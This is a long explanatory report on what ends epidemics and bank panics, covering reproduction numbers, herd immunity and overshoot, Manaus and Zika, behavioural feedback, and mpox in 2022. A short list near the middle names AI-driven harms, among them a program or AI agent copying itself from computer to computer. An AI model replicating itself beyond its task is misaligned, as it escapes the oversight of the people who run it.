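# What actually ends epidemics and financial panics, and whether AI-driven harms would end the same way

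## What counts as the end of an epidemic or a panic?

An epidemic is a rise in cases of a disease above the usual number in a place. A financial panic is a rush to withdraw money from many banks at once. Both grow by spreading from person to person. Each infected person can infect others, and each depositor who withdraws money gives the remaining depositors a reason to follow. In the past this growth has stopped, even when it looked unstoppable, sometimes because people intervened and sometimes without any obvious intervention.

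Artificial intelligence (AI) now offers new ways of doing harm quickly. Whether it is reasonable to expect such harm to run its course, like past epidemics and financial panics, depends on what ended them and whether the same conditions hold for AI. "Ended" can mean several things, so it needs to be defined first.

### When an epidemic stops growing

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infected person causes. They write R0 for its value when nobody is immune or cautious, and Rt for its value at a given time. If Rt stays at 2, one person infects two others, those two infect four, and the tenth round of infections has 1,024 people in it. If Rt stays at 0.5, a thousand cases lead to 500, then 250, then 125, and the chain eventually dies out. An epidemic stops growing when Rt falls below 1.

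Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, set out the simplest standard model, which sorts people into the susceptible (those whom the disease can still infect), the infectious and the recovered. In that model Rt is just R0 multiplied by the share of people who are still susceptible. As people recover and become immune, the product falls, and once it drops below 1 the number of infectious people falls too. The epidemic then ends with some people never infected: it runs short of infectious people before it runs out of susceptible ones. (The share of people who must be immune for this to happen under normal behaviour is the herd immunity threshold.)

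Immunity is only one of the things that can push Rt below 1. The Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause Ebola disease, first appeared in 2007 in a district of western Uganda. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) uses weekly case counts to estimate that Rt was 1.55 before health workers began control measures and 0.50 after. At the first rate, 100 cases lead to 155, then 240, then 372; at the second, they lead to 50, then 25, then about 12. Health workers had no vaccine or drug, and with only 116 confirmed and probable cases, the district still had plenty of susceptible people. The later estimate is shaky because its plausible range, 0.17 to 1.15, includes values at which the outbreak would have kept growing. Better evidence that Rt fell below 1 is that the outbreak was over within six months, according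 to *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks*, a 2026 comparison.

An epidemic can still cause many infections after Rt falls below 1. If Rt stays at some value R below 1, each current case leads to an average of R + R² + R³ + … = R/(1 − R) further cases. That is one further case for each current one when R is 0.5, and nine when R is 0.9. An epidemic with 10,000 active cases and an Rt of 0.9 is shrinking, but it will cause about 90,000 more infections if Rt stays at that level.

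### How a run works

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw any day and lends most of the money out for years as mortgages and business loans. This works because few customers want their cash on an ordinary day, and new deposits roughly replace what they withdraw.

A hypothetical bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $10 million in cash and loans worth $95 million, so it owns $5 million more than it owes. One morning, depositors ask for $30 million. The bank pays out its cash and must raise another $20 million by evening. It cannot make its borrowers repay early, so it sells loans to buyers who know it is desperate and pay 80 cents on the dollar. To raise $20 million it gives up loans worth $25 million, and the $5 million loss wipes out its surplus. It now has $70 million of loans against $70 million of deposits, and the next forced sale will leave it owing more than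 it owns.

That morning the bank was illiquid, meaning it owned enough to pay everyone but not in cash that day. A bank is insolvent when it owns less than it owes. Had a fifth of the borrowers defaulted the week before, the bank would have owned $86 million against debts of $100 million, and it could not have paid all its depositors even if they had waited. A loan of cash, typically from a central bank, can keep an illiquid bank going until its own borrowers repay, but it can't make an insolvent bank solvent. It is hard to tell from outside which condition a bank is in, and, as the example shows, a run can turn an illiquid bank into an insolvent one in a day.

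A run is a rush to withdraw money from one institution, and joining it can be rational. Customers who withdraw first get all their money, while those who come later share whatever remains. So a depositor who thinks the bank is sound still has a reason to withdraw if she expects others to. A panic is runs on many institutions at once. It can start when customers of one bank see trouble at another as a sign of trouble at their own, and it gets worse when the banks all try to sell similar loans at the same time, because the price of those loans then falls for everyone.

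### The possible outcomes

Epidemics can end in three ways. The rarest is eradication, after which the disease infects nobody anywhere. *How epidemics end*, by the historians Charters and Heitman (2021), notes that smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated. Campaigns against Guinea worm, malaria, polio, yaws and hookworm have all either shrunk to local control efforts or had their target dates pushed back.

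Local fade-out is more common. The chain of infections breaks in one place while the pathogen (the virus or other organism that causes the disease) survives elsewhere or in animals. This can happen by chance when few people are infected. If only five people are infected, all five may infect nobody, even if infected people pass the disease to more than one other person on average.

The remaining possibility is that the disease becomes endemic, meaning it persists at a roughly steady or recurring level. Influenza and HIV both became endemic.

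A bank run ends when depositors stop asking for their money or the bank closes. A panic usually ends with some banks closed and the queues at the others gone. Banking has no equivalent of eradicating a disease, because another run is possible as long as banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at will.

### Who decides that it is over

Epidemics rarely stop abruptly, and historians have paid much less attention to how they end than to how they start. Charters and Heitman trace this habit back to Thucydides, who describes the plague of Athens in gruesome detail and then stops mentioning it. They argue that the end of an epidemic is partly negotiated. Officials usually declare an epidemic over when cases have fallen to a level people will tolerate, which is seldom zero. John Graunt, who studied London's death records in the seventeenth century, considered a plague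 epidemic over when plague deaths returned to their normal rate. In 1712 the king of Denmark marked the end of a plague with a day of thanksgiving while new cases were still appearing. Cholera killed 11 people in London in the week that Queen Victoria proclaimed a thanksgiving for its retreat.

An epidemic doesn't end just because the authorities say it has. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Liberia's Ebola outbreak over three times, in May 2015, September 2015 and January 2016, because the virus came back after each of the first two declarations. By the third, Charters and Heitman note, WHO was warning that it expected more flare-ups. Negotiation can settle when the restrictions lift and the emergency money stops, but it has no effect on whether anyone is still infectious.

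Even a strict rule for declaring an epidemic over leaves room for disagreement. In May 2026 Uganda confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus imported from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO's rule is to wait 42 days, twice the longest incubation period, after the last patient tests negative for a second time and leaves care. allAfrica's *Uganda is Ebola-Free* (2026) explains that Uganda's health ministry started its count on 16 June, when the last patient infected inside the country went home. The ministry declared the outbreak over on 28 July. WHO started its count on 16 July, when a patient infected in Congo was discharged, and declared the outbreak over on 27 August. *WHO declares Uganda Ebola-free after 42 days without new cases* (Ruffino, 2026) quotes a senior Ugandan health official who was sure the country had already been free of the virus: "WHO had to wait because that's the process."

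The ministry was asking whether the virus was still spreading among people in Uganda, while WHO was asking whether the country had any cases at all. Uganda's record on local spread is good. Of its 20 cases, 15 were imported and five were locally acquired, according to WHO's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026). Five local infections from 20 cases give a crude reproduction number of about 0.25.

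Panics have no such rule or body. The nearest equivalent is the day a government withdraws its emergency measures and depositors keep their money in the banks.

### Two tests

Because whether an epidemic or a panic is over depends so much on who is asking, two narrower questions are more useful for diseases, banks and AI alike. The first is whether growth stops. The second is whether it stays stopped once people drop their precautions or the authorities lift their emergency measures.

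The first can be met while many people are still catching the disease. *Uganda declares itself Ebola-free as Congo continues to struggle with the outbreak* (Muhumuza, 2026) reported 3,262 confirmed cases in Congo by late July 2026. The total had passed 5,600 by 27 August. By 2 December it had reached 12,550, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Congo therefore averaged a little under 80 new cases a day in August and a little over 70 a day in the next three months. Averages can hide large swings, and these depend on how many people get tested, but they suggest an Rt around 1. Growth may well have stopped in Congo, but the level at which it stopped matters just as much, because thousands of people have died.

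Congo also shows how little the pathogen alone determines the outcome of an outbreak. Health workers ended an outbreak of the same virus in one Ugandan district in 2007. In Congo, where insecurity is worsening, health workers have been following up 79 to 84 percent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent.

Measles illustrates the second test. In 2016 the Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate the disease. Elimination means ending sustained local spread, which is a weaker standard than eradication. The region later lost that status, regained it in 2024 and lost it again in November 2025 after measles re-established itself in Canada. A year later the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their status too, because a single lineage of the virus had circulated continuously in each country for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose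 measles elimination status* (2026). PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026) reports that this was the first such loss for the United States in 26 years. Elimination is a real ending, but it lasts only while communities keep up vaccination. Health officials say that keeping measles out takes two vaccine doses for at least 95 percent of people in every community.

In a panic, the second test is about guarantees and emergency loans. If depositors stop withdrawing their money because the government has promised to cover their losses, no one knows until the promise expires whether they trust the bank.

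### Burnout, and endings that somebody brings about

Burnout is an ending caused by the epidemic or panic itself, without anyone deciding to end it. An epidemic burns out when it stops because most people have already had the disease. Health workers found and isolated the cases in Uganda's outbreaks of 2007 and 2026, so those outbreaks did not burn out.

Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model*, use "burnout" more narrowly, for a new pathogen that dies out completely after a major epidemic. They calculated that this is almost certain for a typical short infection that leaves people immune, in a population of realistic size where everyone mixes with everyone. Since many such infections are still around, something missing from the model must be sustaining them, and they conclude that a supply of newborn, susceptible people is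 not enough. *Phylodynamic theory of persistence, extinction and speciation of rapidly adapting pathogens* suggests that a virus can persist by mutating until old immunity no longer recognises it, or because geography slows the epidemic so that it never runs out of susceptible people everywhere at once. It also gives Zika, which swept French Polynesia and the Americas and left a large share of people immune, as a recent example of boom and bust. Burnout therefore seems to require that susceptible people run out faster than new ones appear, and that the pathogen does not change much in the meantime.

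Burning out also does a lot of harm. An epidemic that burns out has first infected a great many people, and a bank run burns out when the bank has no money left to pay depositors. When a central bank lends the bank cash and depositors go home, the intervention has ended the run and prevented most of the damage.

Ordinary caution is hard to classify. People who stay at home because their neighbours are ill are trying to protect themselves rather than end the epidemic, so their caution counts as burnout under the definition. But it leaves them as susceptible as before, so an ending that depends on it may fail the second test as soon as they relax.

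### Four AI-driven harms

An AI-driven harm is damage that AI systems cause, or that people cause with AI at a scale or speed they could not otherwise reach. Four kinds serve as test cases:

- Attackers use AI to find software flaws, which are programming errors they can exploit, and break into the many systems that share them.
- Swindlers use AI to imitate the voice, face or writing of someone the victim trusts, and ask for money.
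- A program or AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) copies itself from one computer to the next.
- AI speeds up a bank run or a market crash, because software moves money or sells assets faster than people can react.

These four harms differ in ways that affect how they might end. Only the self-spreading program has a literal reproduction number, since each computer it takes over can infect others. Swindlers repeat a voice-cloning scam because it makes money, and their victims don't pass it on to other people. Installing an update that removes a software flaw is a bit like vaccination, except that AI may have found another flaw by then. In an AI-driven bank run, the bank is still either illiquid or insolvent, but there is much less time to find out which. One of the four harms could therefore burn out while another needs a rescue and a third becomes endemic.

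## When does an epidemic run out of people to infect?

As a disease spreads, fewer susceptible people are left to infect, and this depletion eventually ends the epidemic. In 1927, William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a model of this process that epidemiologists still build on. It shows how many people must catch a disease before the epidemic stops growing, and how many more catch it afterwards.

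### Why growth stops

This is the susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model that Huang and Morris set out. The model assumes that nobody is born, dies or moves away, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that people who recover stay immune (Peskin, 2020, *The SIR Epidemic Model*).

Let s, i and r be the shares of a town's people in the three groups. Suppose each infectious person has a contacts a day that are close enough to pass on the disease. Only a share s of those contacts are with susceptible people, so the town as a whole gains a × s × i new infections a day. Meanwhile a share b of the infectious people recover. So each day:

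- s changes by −a s i
- i changes by a s i − b i
- r changes by b i

If b is a quarter, the average infection lasts 1/b, or four days. If a is a half, an infected person makes an average of one infecting contact every two days, and so infects two people in four days when everyone is susceptible. R0 is therefore a/b, which here is 2.

The second line equals i × (a s − b), which is positive while s is above b/a, or 1/R0, and negative when s is below it. So the number of infectious people rises until the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, and then it falls. By then, a share 1 − 1/R0 of the town has caught the disease. This share is the herd immunity threshold, which is 50 percent when R0 is 2 and 67 percent when R0 is 3. Ashby and Best (2021), in *Herd immunity*, put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, which makes its threshold 92 to 94 percent.

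### Why it doesn't stop there

A town has the most infectious people on the day it crosses the threshold. Peskin derives their share of the population as 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which is 15 percent when R0 is 2. In a town of 10,000, 5,000 people have caught the disease by that day, and about 1,530 of them can still pass it on. Each now causes slightly less than one new infection on average, but together they still cause many. Epidemiologists call these cases beyond the threshold overshoot.

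To find the total, divide the first of the three lines by the third. Time drops out, and what remains is that s falls by R0 × s for each unit by which r rises. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, so s = e^(−R0 r). When the epidemic is over nobody is infectious. If z is the share of people who ever caught the disease, then r = z and s = 1 − z, which gives the final-size equation:

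z = 1 − e^(−R0 z)

The same equation can be derived more intuitively. If a share z of the town catches the disease and each of those people has R0 infecting contacts at random, the average resident receives R0 × z of those contacts. The chance of receiving none is e^(−R0 z), so this is the share of the town that escapes infection.

The equation has no neat solution, but we can solve it by repeatedly correcting a guess. With R0 = 2, a guess of 0.5 on the right-hand side gives 0.63. Substituting each result back in gives 0.72, 0.76 and 0.78, and the sequence settles at 0.80.

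| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infectious at the peak | Final size | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% | 25 points |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 30 points |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% | 27 points |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 99% | 19 points |

When R0 is 2, more than a third of all infections happen after a town has reached herd immunity. A town that vaccinates half its people before the disease arrives crosses the same threshold with nobody infectious, so it avoids this overshoot. Slowing the epidemic before herd immunity also reduces the overshoot, because fewer people are infectious when the town reaches the threshold.

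When R0 is above 1, starting with ten cases in a town instead of one makes the epidemic arrive sooner but barely changes its final size. Below 1, the total number of infections depends on how many cases arrive from outside, and the size of the town doesn't matter.

Cases can peak before a population reaches the herd immunity threshold. Ashby and Best point out that after the first waves of COVID-19 in early 2020, blood tests in most places showed that only 5 to 10 percent of people had caught the virus. Some commentators took the fall in cases as a sign of herd immunity, but cases rose again later that year.

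### Some people are easier to infect than others

The SIR model assumes everyone is equally easy to infect, but a bus driver meets far more people than someone who works from home, and immune systems differ too. The people most at risk tend to catch a disease first. Those still susceptible are then harder to infect, on average, than the population was at the start, so Rt falls faster than the model predicts.

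In a hypothetical town where R0 is 3 and a fifth of the people are six times as easy to infect as the rest, Rt falls to 1 once 43 percent of the town has caught the disease. By then, 90 percent of the easily infected fifth have caught it, but only 32 percent of everyone else. If everyone were equally easy to infect, Rt would still be 1.7 at that point, and the epidemic would keep growing until 67 percent of the town had been infected.

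Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, give a general formula. They measure how much people differ by the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its average. They assume that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can put most people below the average and a few far above it. Rt is then R0 × S^(1 + CV²), where S is the susceptible share, and setting Rt to 1 gives:

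threshold = 1 − R0^(−1/(1 + CV²))

With R0 at 3, the threshold is 67 percent if everyone is alike (CV = 0), 42 percent if CV is 1 and 20 percent if CV is 2. The threshold falls further when people differ in how many contacts they have, because the most sociable people catch the disease more easily and pass it on to more people. The formula then uses 2CV² in place of CV², so a CV of 1 gives a threshold of 31 percent rather than 42 percent.

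This lower threshold applies only to immunity that people get by catching the disease. Vaccinating people at random does not target those who are easiest to infect, so it still has to cover 1 − 1/R0 of the population.

How far the threshold falls for a real disease depends on the CV, which nobody has a good way to measure. In *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) call the effect almost impossible to quantify. Researchers have instead inferred it. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) added differences in age and social activity to a model of COVID-19 and got a threshold of about 40 percent.

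*Turbulent Epidemics* (Müller, Lorke and colleagues, 2026) compares the uneven spread of COVID-19 across German counties in the winter of 2020–21 with simulated epidemics. The simulations reproduced the unevenness only when infections clustered locally and people differed in susceptibility. The paper concludes that the wave would probably have stopped by itself after 20 to 35 percent of people had caught the virus. That figure assumes people kept behaving as they did that autumn, when many were already being careful, so it is not a herd immunity threshold in the usual sense. The comparison is qualitative, and the simulated population is idealised.

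### When the most exposed people change

Montalbán and colleagues' formula assumes that the same people stay at high risk. But someone who goes to many parties in March may stay at home in October, while a neighbour who isolated in spring starts going out again. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, argue that this makes a population's early immunity fragile. An epidemic can stop because most of the people who happen to be sociable that season have had the disease, then start again once other people become sociable.

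They measure the strength of depletion by an "immunity factor" λ, with Rt = R0 × S^λ, where S is the fraction of people still susceptible. If everyone is alike, λ is 1, and immunity in 10 percent of people cuts Rt by 10 percent. They estimate that λ was 4.5 in New York City's first COVID-19 wave, so the same 10 percent cut Rt by 38 percent. But they put the lasting part of λ, which comes from some people always being more exposed, at only about 2. With R0 at 3, a factor of 4.5 stops growth when 22 percent of people have had the disease, while a factor of 2 requires 42 percent. A city between those two figures appears to have herd immunity, but the protection is temporary and will fade within months.

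In one of their simulations, everyone is equally sociable in the long run, but each person's level of social activity changes over about 150 days. With R0 at 2.5 and some precautions in the first 100 days, the epidemic comes in several waves. It ends with close to 60 percent of people infected, which is the simple model's threshold, so there is almost no overshoot.

Tkachenko and colleagues projected what would happen if New York City dropped every precaution in mid-June 2020. Their model produced a second wave with about 35,000 more deaths when λ was 1, and no second wave when λ was 5. The city had no second wave that summer but did have one in late autumn, which fits the idea of temporary immunity. This isn't strong evidence, because many New Yorkers were still wearing masks and keeping their distance. The estimate of λ has a similar weakness, since it comes from weeks when stay-at-home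 orders were in force. Correcting for how much people moved around lowered it only to 4.1, but mobility data do not record masks or how close people stand to each other. Depletion and caution both lower Rt, so their effects are hard to separate when they happen together, as they did with mpox in 2022.

### What refills the pool

After an epidemic with an R0 of 3, only 6 percent of people are still susceptible. Infections cannot start growing again until that share passes a third. How long this takes depends on where new susceptible people come from.

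Births add susceptible people slowly. If people live for 70 years on average, newborns replace about a seventieth of the population each year, and the susceptible share takes about 24 years to climb from 6 percent to a third. Waning immunity, which occurs with whooping cough, can be much faster. If protection lasts two years on average, the same climb takes about eight months. A new variant is fastest. If it can infect just 30 percent of the people who have recovered, the susceptible share jumps past a third as soon as the variant appears. Influenza viruses change so often that people need a new vaccine every year.

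If new susceptible people keep arriving at a steady rate, the disease becomes endemic. When the susceptible share of the population is above 1/R0, each case causes more than one new case, and the growing number of infections uses up susceptible people faster than they arrive. When the share is below 1/R0, infections dwindle and the susceptible share rises again. The share therefore moves back towards 1/R0, where each case causes exactly one more and the number of infections holds steady.

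The model also gives the yearly number of infections once the disease reaches a steady level. When births are the only source of new susceptible people, they must balance new infections plus the deaths of people who never caught the disease. The yearly number of infections is then the population divided by the average lifespan, times (1 − 1/R0). For measles in a country of 50 million people, with an R0 of 15 and a lifespan of 70 years, this is about 670,000. The United Kingdom had roughly 50 million people in 1950, and Ashby and Best report that it recorded between 200,000 and 800,000 measles cases a year before vaccination. Infections are far more frequent when immunity wanes. With an R0 of 3 and protection that lasts two years, about a third of the population catches the disease every year, indefinitely.

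A vaccination programme works by protecting children as fast as they are born. In the United Kingdom, measles vaccination reached the 93 percent threshold in 1992, and the country had no more than 500 cases a year for the next ten years. After false claims linked the vaccine to autism, uptake fell to 80 percent in 2004, and outbreaks returned.

A disease can die out before it becomes endemic. In the years after a large first wave, so few people may be infectious that the last of them infects nobody. Parsons and colleagues calculated that this burnout is almost certain for many infections, and a 24-year wait for new susceptible people helps explain why. But the disease has to die out everywhere, or travellers will bring it back. *Endemic infectious states below the epidemic threshold and beyond herd immunity* (Aguilar, Arregui García and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,600 isolated towns of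 100,000 people each, with an R0 of 0.8 and one imported case arriving somewhere every ten days. In one run, at least one town was infected at all times for 171 days, although every local outbreak was shrinking. The infection persisted similarly in simulated towns that had already passed the herd immunity threshold.

### Zika in Latin America

Zika, a virus that mosquitoes carry from person to person, can cause severe birth defects. It was new to the Americas when it spread through Brazil in 2015, so nearly everyone there was susceptible. Countries in the region reported more than half a million suspected and confirmed cases in 2016 and about 30,000 in 2018, even though they had no vaccine.

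Depletion is a plausible explanation. Netto and colleagues reported in 2017 that 63 percent of the people they tested in Salvador, one of the worst-hit Brazilian cities, had antibodies to Zika. If R0 was 2, that is above the 50 percent threshold and would have brought Rt down to 0.74 even without precautions. If R0 was 3, Rt would still have been about 1.1, so something else must have helped bring it below 1. Depletion is also plausible because Zika infection appears to protect people for years, and the virus has not changed enough to evade that protection.

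Other things also changed. Mosquito numbers rise and fall with the weather, people used repellent, and doctors probably looked less hard for Zika once the emergency had passed. The antibody figure is also uncertain, because antibodies to dengue, a related virus common in Brazil, can cause a false positive on some Zika tests.

### Manaus

Manaus, a city of more than two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. By early May it was recording about 4.5 times its usual number of deaths. Cases then fell, and kept falling even as the city relaxed its restrictions.

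In *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), Buss, Prete and colleagues used blood donations to estimate how many people in Manaus had caught the virus. The share with antibodies was about 5 percent in April, 45 percent in May and 53 percent in June. By October it had dropped to 26 percent, because antibodies fade. To correct for this, they assumed that few people caught the virus in July and August, so any decline in those months was due to fading. The corrected estimate was 66 percent by July and 76 percent (plausible range 67 to 98 percent) by October. With an R0 of 2.5 to 3, the simple model puts the threshold at 60 to 67 percent, which Manaus appeared to have passed.

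A second wave began in November 2020, along with a new variant called Gamma. *Deciphering Multifactorial Correlations of COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality* reports that deaths in the surrounding state of Amazonas in January 2021 were almost double those of May 2020.

One response is that the 76 percent figure was wrong. Wei, Musa and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2*. If each wave had infected 76 percent of the city, they reason, at least 52 percent of its people would have caught the virus twice, yet the whole state had only three confirmed reinfections. Their model reproduces both waves if 30 percent of people caught the virus in the first and 40 percent in the second. In that case, Manaus was far below the threshold in October.

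Neither part of this argument is very strong. Confirming a reinfection takes two positive tests some time apart, and Buss and colleagues found that only 2.7 percent of residents had had even one laboratory test for the virus by September. Wei and colleagues chose their model's settings, including when transmission rose and fell, to produce two waves of about the right shape. The model therefore shows that 30 and 40 percent are possible, but not that they are correct.

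Other estimates don't settle the matter:

- *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, which covers eight Brazilian cities, puts Manaus at 75 percent by December 2020. But it also relies on blood donors and a correction for fading antibodies, so it is not much of an independent check.
- *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* arrives at 77 percent by May 2021, after both waves. If 76 percent had already caught the virus by October, that leaves almost no room for the second wave. Seriously ill patients from elsewhere in the state went to hospital in Manaus, which distorts this estimate.
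- A household survey found antibodies in only 14 percent of people in June 2020. It tested just 250 people, with a less sensitive test.

An estimate that the first wave infected around half the city is easier to defend than 30 or 76 percent. The June estimate of 53 percent came before antibodies had faded much, so it needs the least correction. *Reinfection by the SARS-CoV-2 Gamma variant in blood donors in Manaus, Brazil* (Prete, Buss and colleagues, 2022) also found signs of first-wave infection in 123 of 238 repeat blood donors. Wei and colleagues object that blood donors may be healthier and more sociable than their neighbours, so the figure may not hold for the whole city. If it does, an R0 of 3 would give an Rt of about 1.5 once people went back to normal life.

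But suppose that 76 percent is right. Prete and colleagues looked for donors whose antibodies had faded and then risen again, which suggests a second infection. Of 59 Gamma infections, 8 (14 percent) were clear reinfections, and a looser definition raises the share to 39 percent. They estimate that a previous infection cut the risk of catching Gamma by 85 percent on the strict definition and by 40 percent on the loosest. If 76 percent of people had already been infected once, Manaus would have been as open to Gamma as a city where 35 to 70 percent of people had no immunity. With an R0 of 3, Rt would be between just over 1 and 2.1, and there is good evidence that Gamma spread more easily than earlier variants.

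So a second wave was possible whichever side of the dispute was right, because either too few people had caught the virus for it to run out of people to infect, or enough had but the virus changed.

### What depletion requires

Depletion can permanently end an epidemic only if the pool of susceptible people is finite. A town's population is close enough to fixed over a single epidemic, but it is much less clear that the stock of undiscovered software flaws is fixed.

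Exposure also has to leave lasting protection. People who have had measles, for example, are immune for life. When exposure leaves no protection, the number of people who can be infected never shrinks, no matter how many the disease reaches.

An epidemic runs out of people to infect only if new susceptible people arrive slowly compared with how fast it spreads, and the pathogen changes slowly. If either condition fails, growth still stops, but the disease becomes endemic or returns in another wave.

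## How much of the decline is people changing what they do?

When the first waves of COVID-19 receded in spring 2020, at least nine in ten people in most places were still susceptible, so something other than depletion must have pushed Rt below 1. The most likely cause is that people were meeting far less, partly because governments told them to and partly because they were afraid. Behavioural feedback, in which people become more careful as visible harm rises and less careful as it falls, can stop an epidemic long before immunity does.

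### Adding caution to the model

In the SIR model, people keep meeting at the same rate however many of their neighbours are dying. To drop that assumption, let c be the number of contacts that could pass on the disease, as a fraction of the normal number. Then:

Rt = R0 × s × c

Here s is the susceptible share, as before. In ordinary life c is 1. If people see half as many others, or wear masks that block half of all infections, c is 0.5.

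Suppose R0 is 3 and 90 percent of people are still susceptible. With normal contacts, Rt is 2.7. Growth stops when contacts fall to 1/2.7, or about 37 percent, of normal. If people then return to their old habits, Rt goes back to 2.7, because hardly anyone has become immune. With normal contacts, growth would stop only after the disease infected another 57 percent of the population.

The next step is to let c depend on how much harm people see. Take a city of a million people who halve their contacts when 10 people a day are dying, and cut them to a quarter when 30 are. A formula that does this is c = 1/(1 + D/10), where D is daily deaths. Putting it into the equation and setting Rt to 1 gives:

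D = 10 × (R0 × s − 1)

With R0 at 3 and s at 0.9, Rt is 1 when 17 people are dying a day. When fewer are dying, residents mix enough for Rt to rise above 1, and deaths go up. When more are dying, residents mix less and deaths come down. The epidemic therefore settles on a plateau at that level.

The plateau sinks slowly as people become immune. If one infection in 200 is fatal, 17 deaths a day means 3,400 infections a day, and the daily death toll halves about every four months. It approaches zero only as the susceptible share approaches a third. By the end, 67 percent of the city has caught the disease, which is the herd immunity threshold. If nobody had been careful, 94 percent would have caught it. Caution prevents the infections beyond the threshold, but it can't keep the total below the threshold unless a vaccine arrives or people stay careful after the deaths have stopped.

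This feedback makes it hard to judge whether a protective measure works. Suppose everyone in the city starts wearing masks that cut transmission by a fifth. Deaths settle at about 12 a day instead of 17, but Rt is 1 both before and after, so anyone judging by Rt would conclude that the masks did nothing. If the city instead gets a drug that halves the risk of dying from an infection, deaths eventually return to 17 a day and infections double, because people respond to the lower risk by meeting more often. Real people are less predictable than this formula, and many of them watch case counts or hospital beds rather than deaths.

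### Why caution produces waves

The plateau depends on people reacting at once, but deaths from COVID-19 come about three weeks after infection. If Rt is 2.7 and each round of infections takes five days, infections multiply about 50-fold in 20 days. By the time deaths frighten people, the epidemic is far larger than it was when those who died were infected. People then cut their contacts well below 37 percent of normal, and infections collapse. Deaths stay high for another few weeks. As they fall, people start meeting again, and because most are still susceptible, a new wave begins.

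Successive waves tend to shrink because each one leaves fewer susceptible people. They come further apart if people stay careful out of habit, and closer together if people tire of it. Waves can recur without a new variant, births or fading immunity, so a second wave alone is not evidence that the pathogen has changed.

In *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (2020), the economists Andrew Atkeson, Karen Kopecky and Tao Zha compared the growth rate of daily deaths across countries and US states. The rate varied widely at first, but almost everywhere it fell close to zero within 20 to 30 days of the twenty-fifth death and then stayed around zero or below. The economists inferred that Rt had hovered around 1 in nearly all of these places, although their governments had quite different policies.

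Behavioural feedback predicts this plateau, but governments respond to deaths too. A health minister who closes restaurants when hospitals fill up and reopens them when hospitals empty creates the same plateau as customers who stay away when they are frightened. An Rt near 1 is therefore good evidence of feedback, but it does little to show whether the public or the government was responsible.

### Fear or orders?

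In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from the effect of people's own choices. They used phone location records to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020. They then compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a county or state line, where only one side had an order. Customers on both sides had seen the same news and faced much the same outbreak, so a difference in visits should reflect the order.

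Visits to businesses fell by 60 percent, and stay-at-home orders accounted for only 7 of those 60 percentage points. People had begun staying away before the orders came. They stayed away more where more people nearby had died, and they switched from busy shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only a little.

However, comparing the two sides of a boundary misses the effect of anything they share, which by late March included closed schools, cancelled events and a declared national emergency. If a city's order also alarmed people in the suburbs across the county line, the method counts their caution as voluntary. So the 7 points measure the effect of adding one more local order, which was only a small part of what governments did. Shop visits are also only a rough guide to infections, many of which happen at home, at work or at parties.

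Studies of transmission attribute more of the decline to government measures. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, also published in 2021, Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann and colleagues compared the timing of measures in 41 countries. They estimated that closing schools and universities, and limiting gatherings to ten people, each cut Rt by around 40 percent. This method errs in the opposite direction, because it counts any voluntary caution that began at the same time as a measure as part of that measure's effect. But they found that stay-at-home orders added comparatively little once other measures were in place, which is close to what Goolsbee and Syverson found.

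The best argument for orders is that people take care mainly to protect themselves. A healthy 25-year-old has little to fear from COVID-19 but can still infect her grandmother. In 2020 Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues compared bank customers' spending in Denmark, which shut down much of its economy, and Sweden, which mostly did not. Spending fell by about 29 percent in Denmark and 25 percent in Sweden, so again most of the drop happened without a shutdown. But the shutdown made young Danes cut back more than they would have otherwise, and older Danes cut back less, apparently because fewer people around them were infected.

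An order can also stay in force after fear has faded. In the model, people relax as deaths fall, so fear alone tends to hold Rt near 1. To get cases close to zero, people would have to keep their contacts below 37 percent of normal while hardly anyone is dying, and few will do that voluntarily. Fear probably accounts for most of the early drop in shopping trips, but its share of the drop in infections is still unsettled.

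### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a viral disease related to smallpox that spreads through close contact. In 2022 it reached more than 110 countries, mainly through sex between men. Cases in Europe rose steeply from May and then fell just as steeply. The outbreak is a useful test of voluntary caution because health authorities mostly asked men to be careful rather than ordering them to.

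Vaccines came too late to start the decline in much of Europe. Cases in the Paris region peaked in the week of 27 June, and mass vaccination began there on 11 July. In the Netherlands the decline began about two weeks before mass vaccination, and Belgian cases were already falling when preventive vaccination began on 8 August. The main remaining explanations are caution and immunity from infection, and researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

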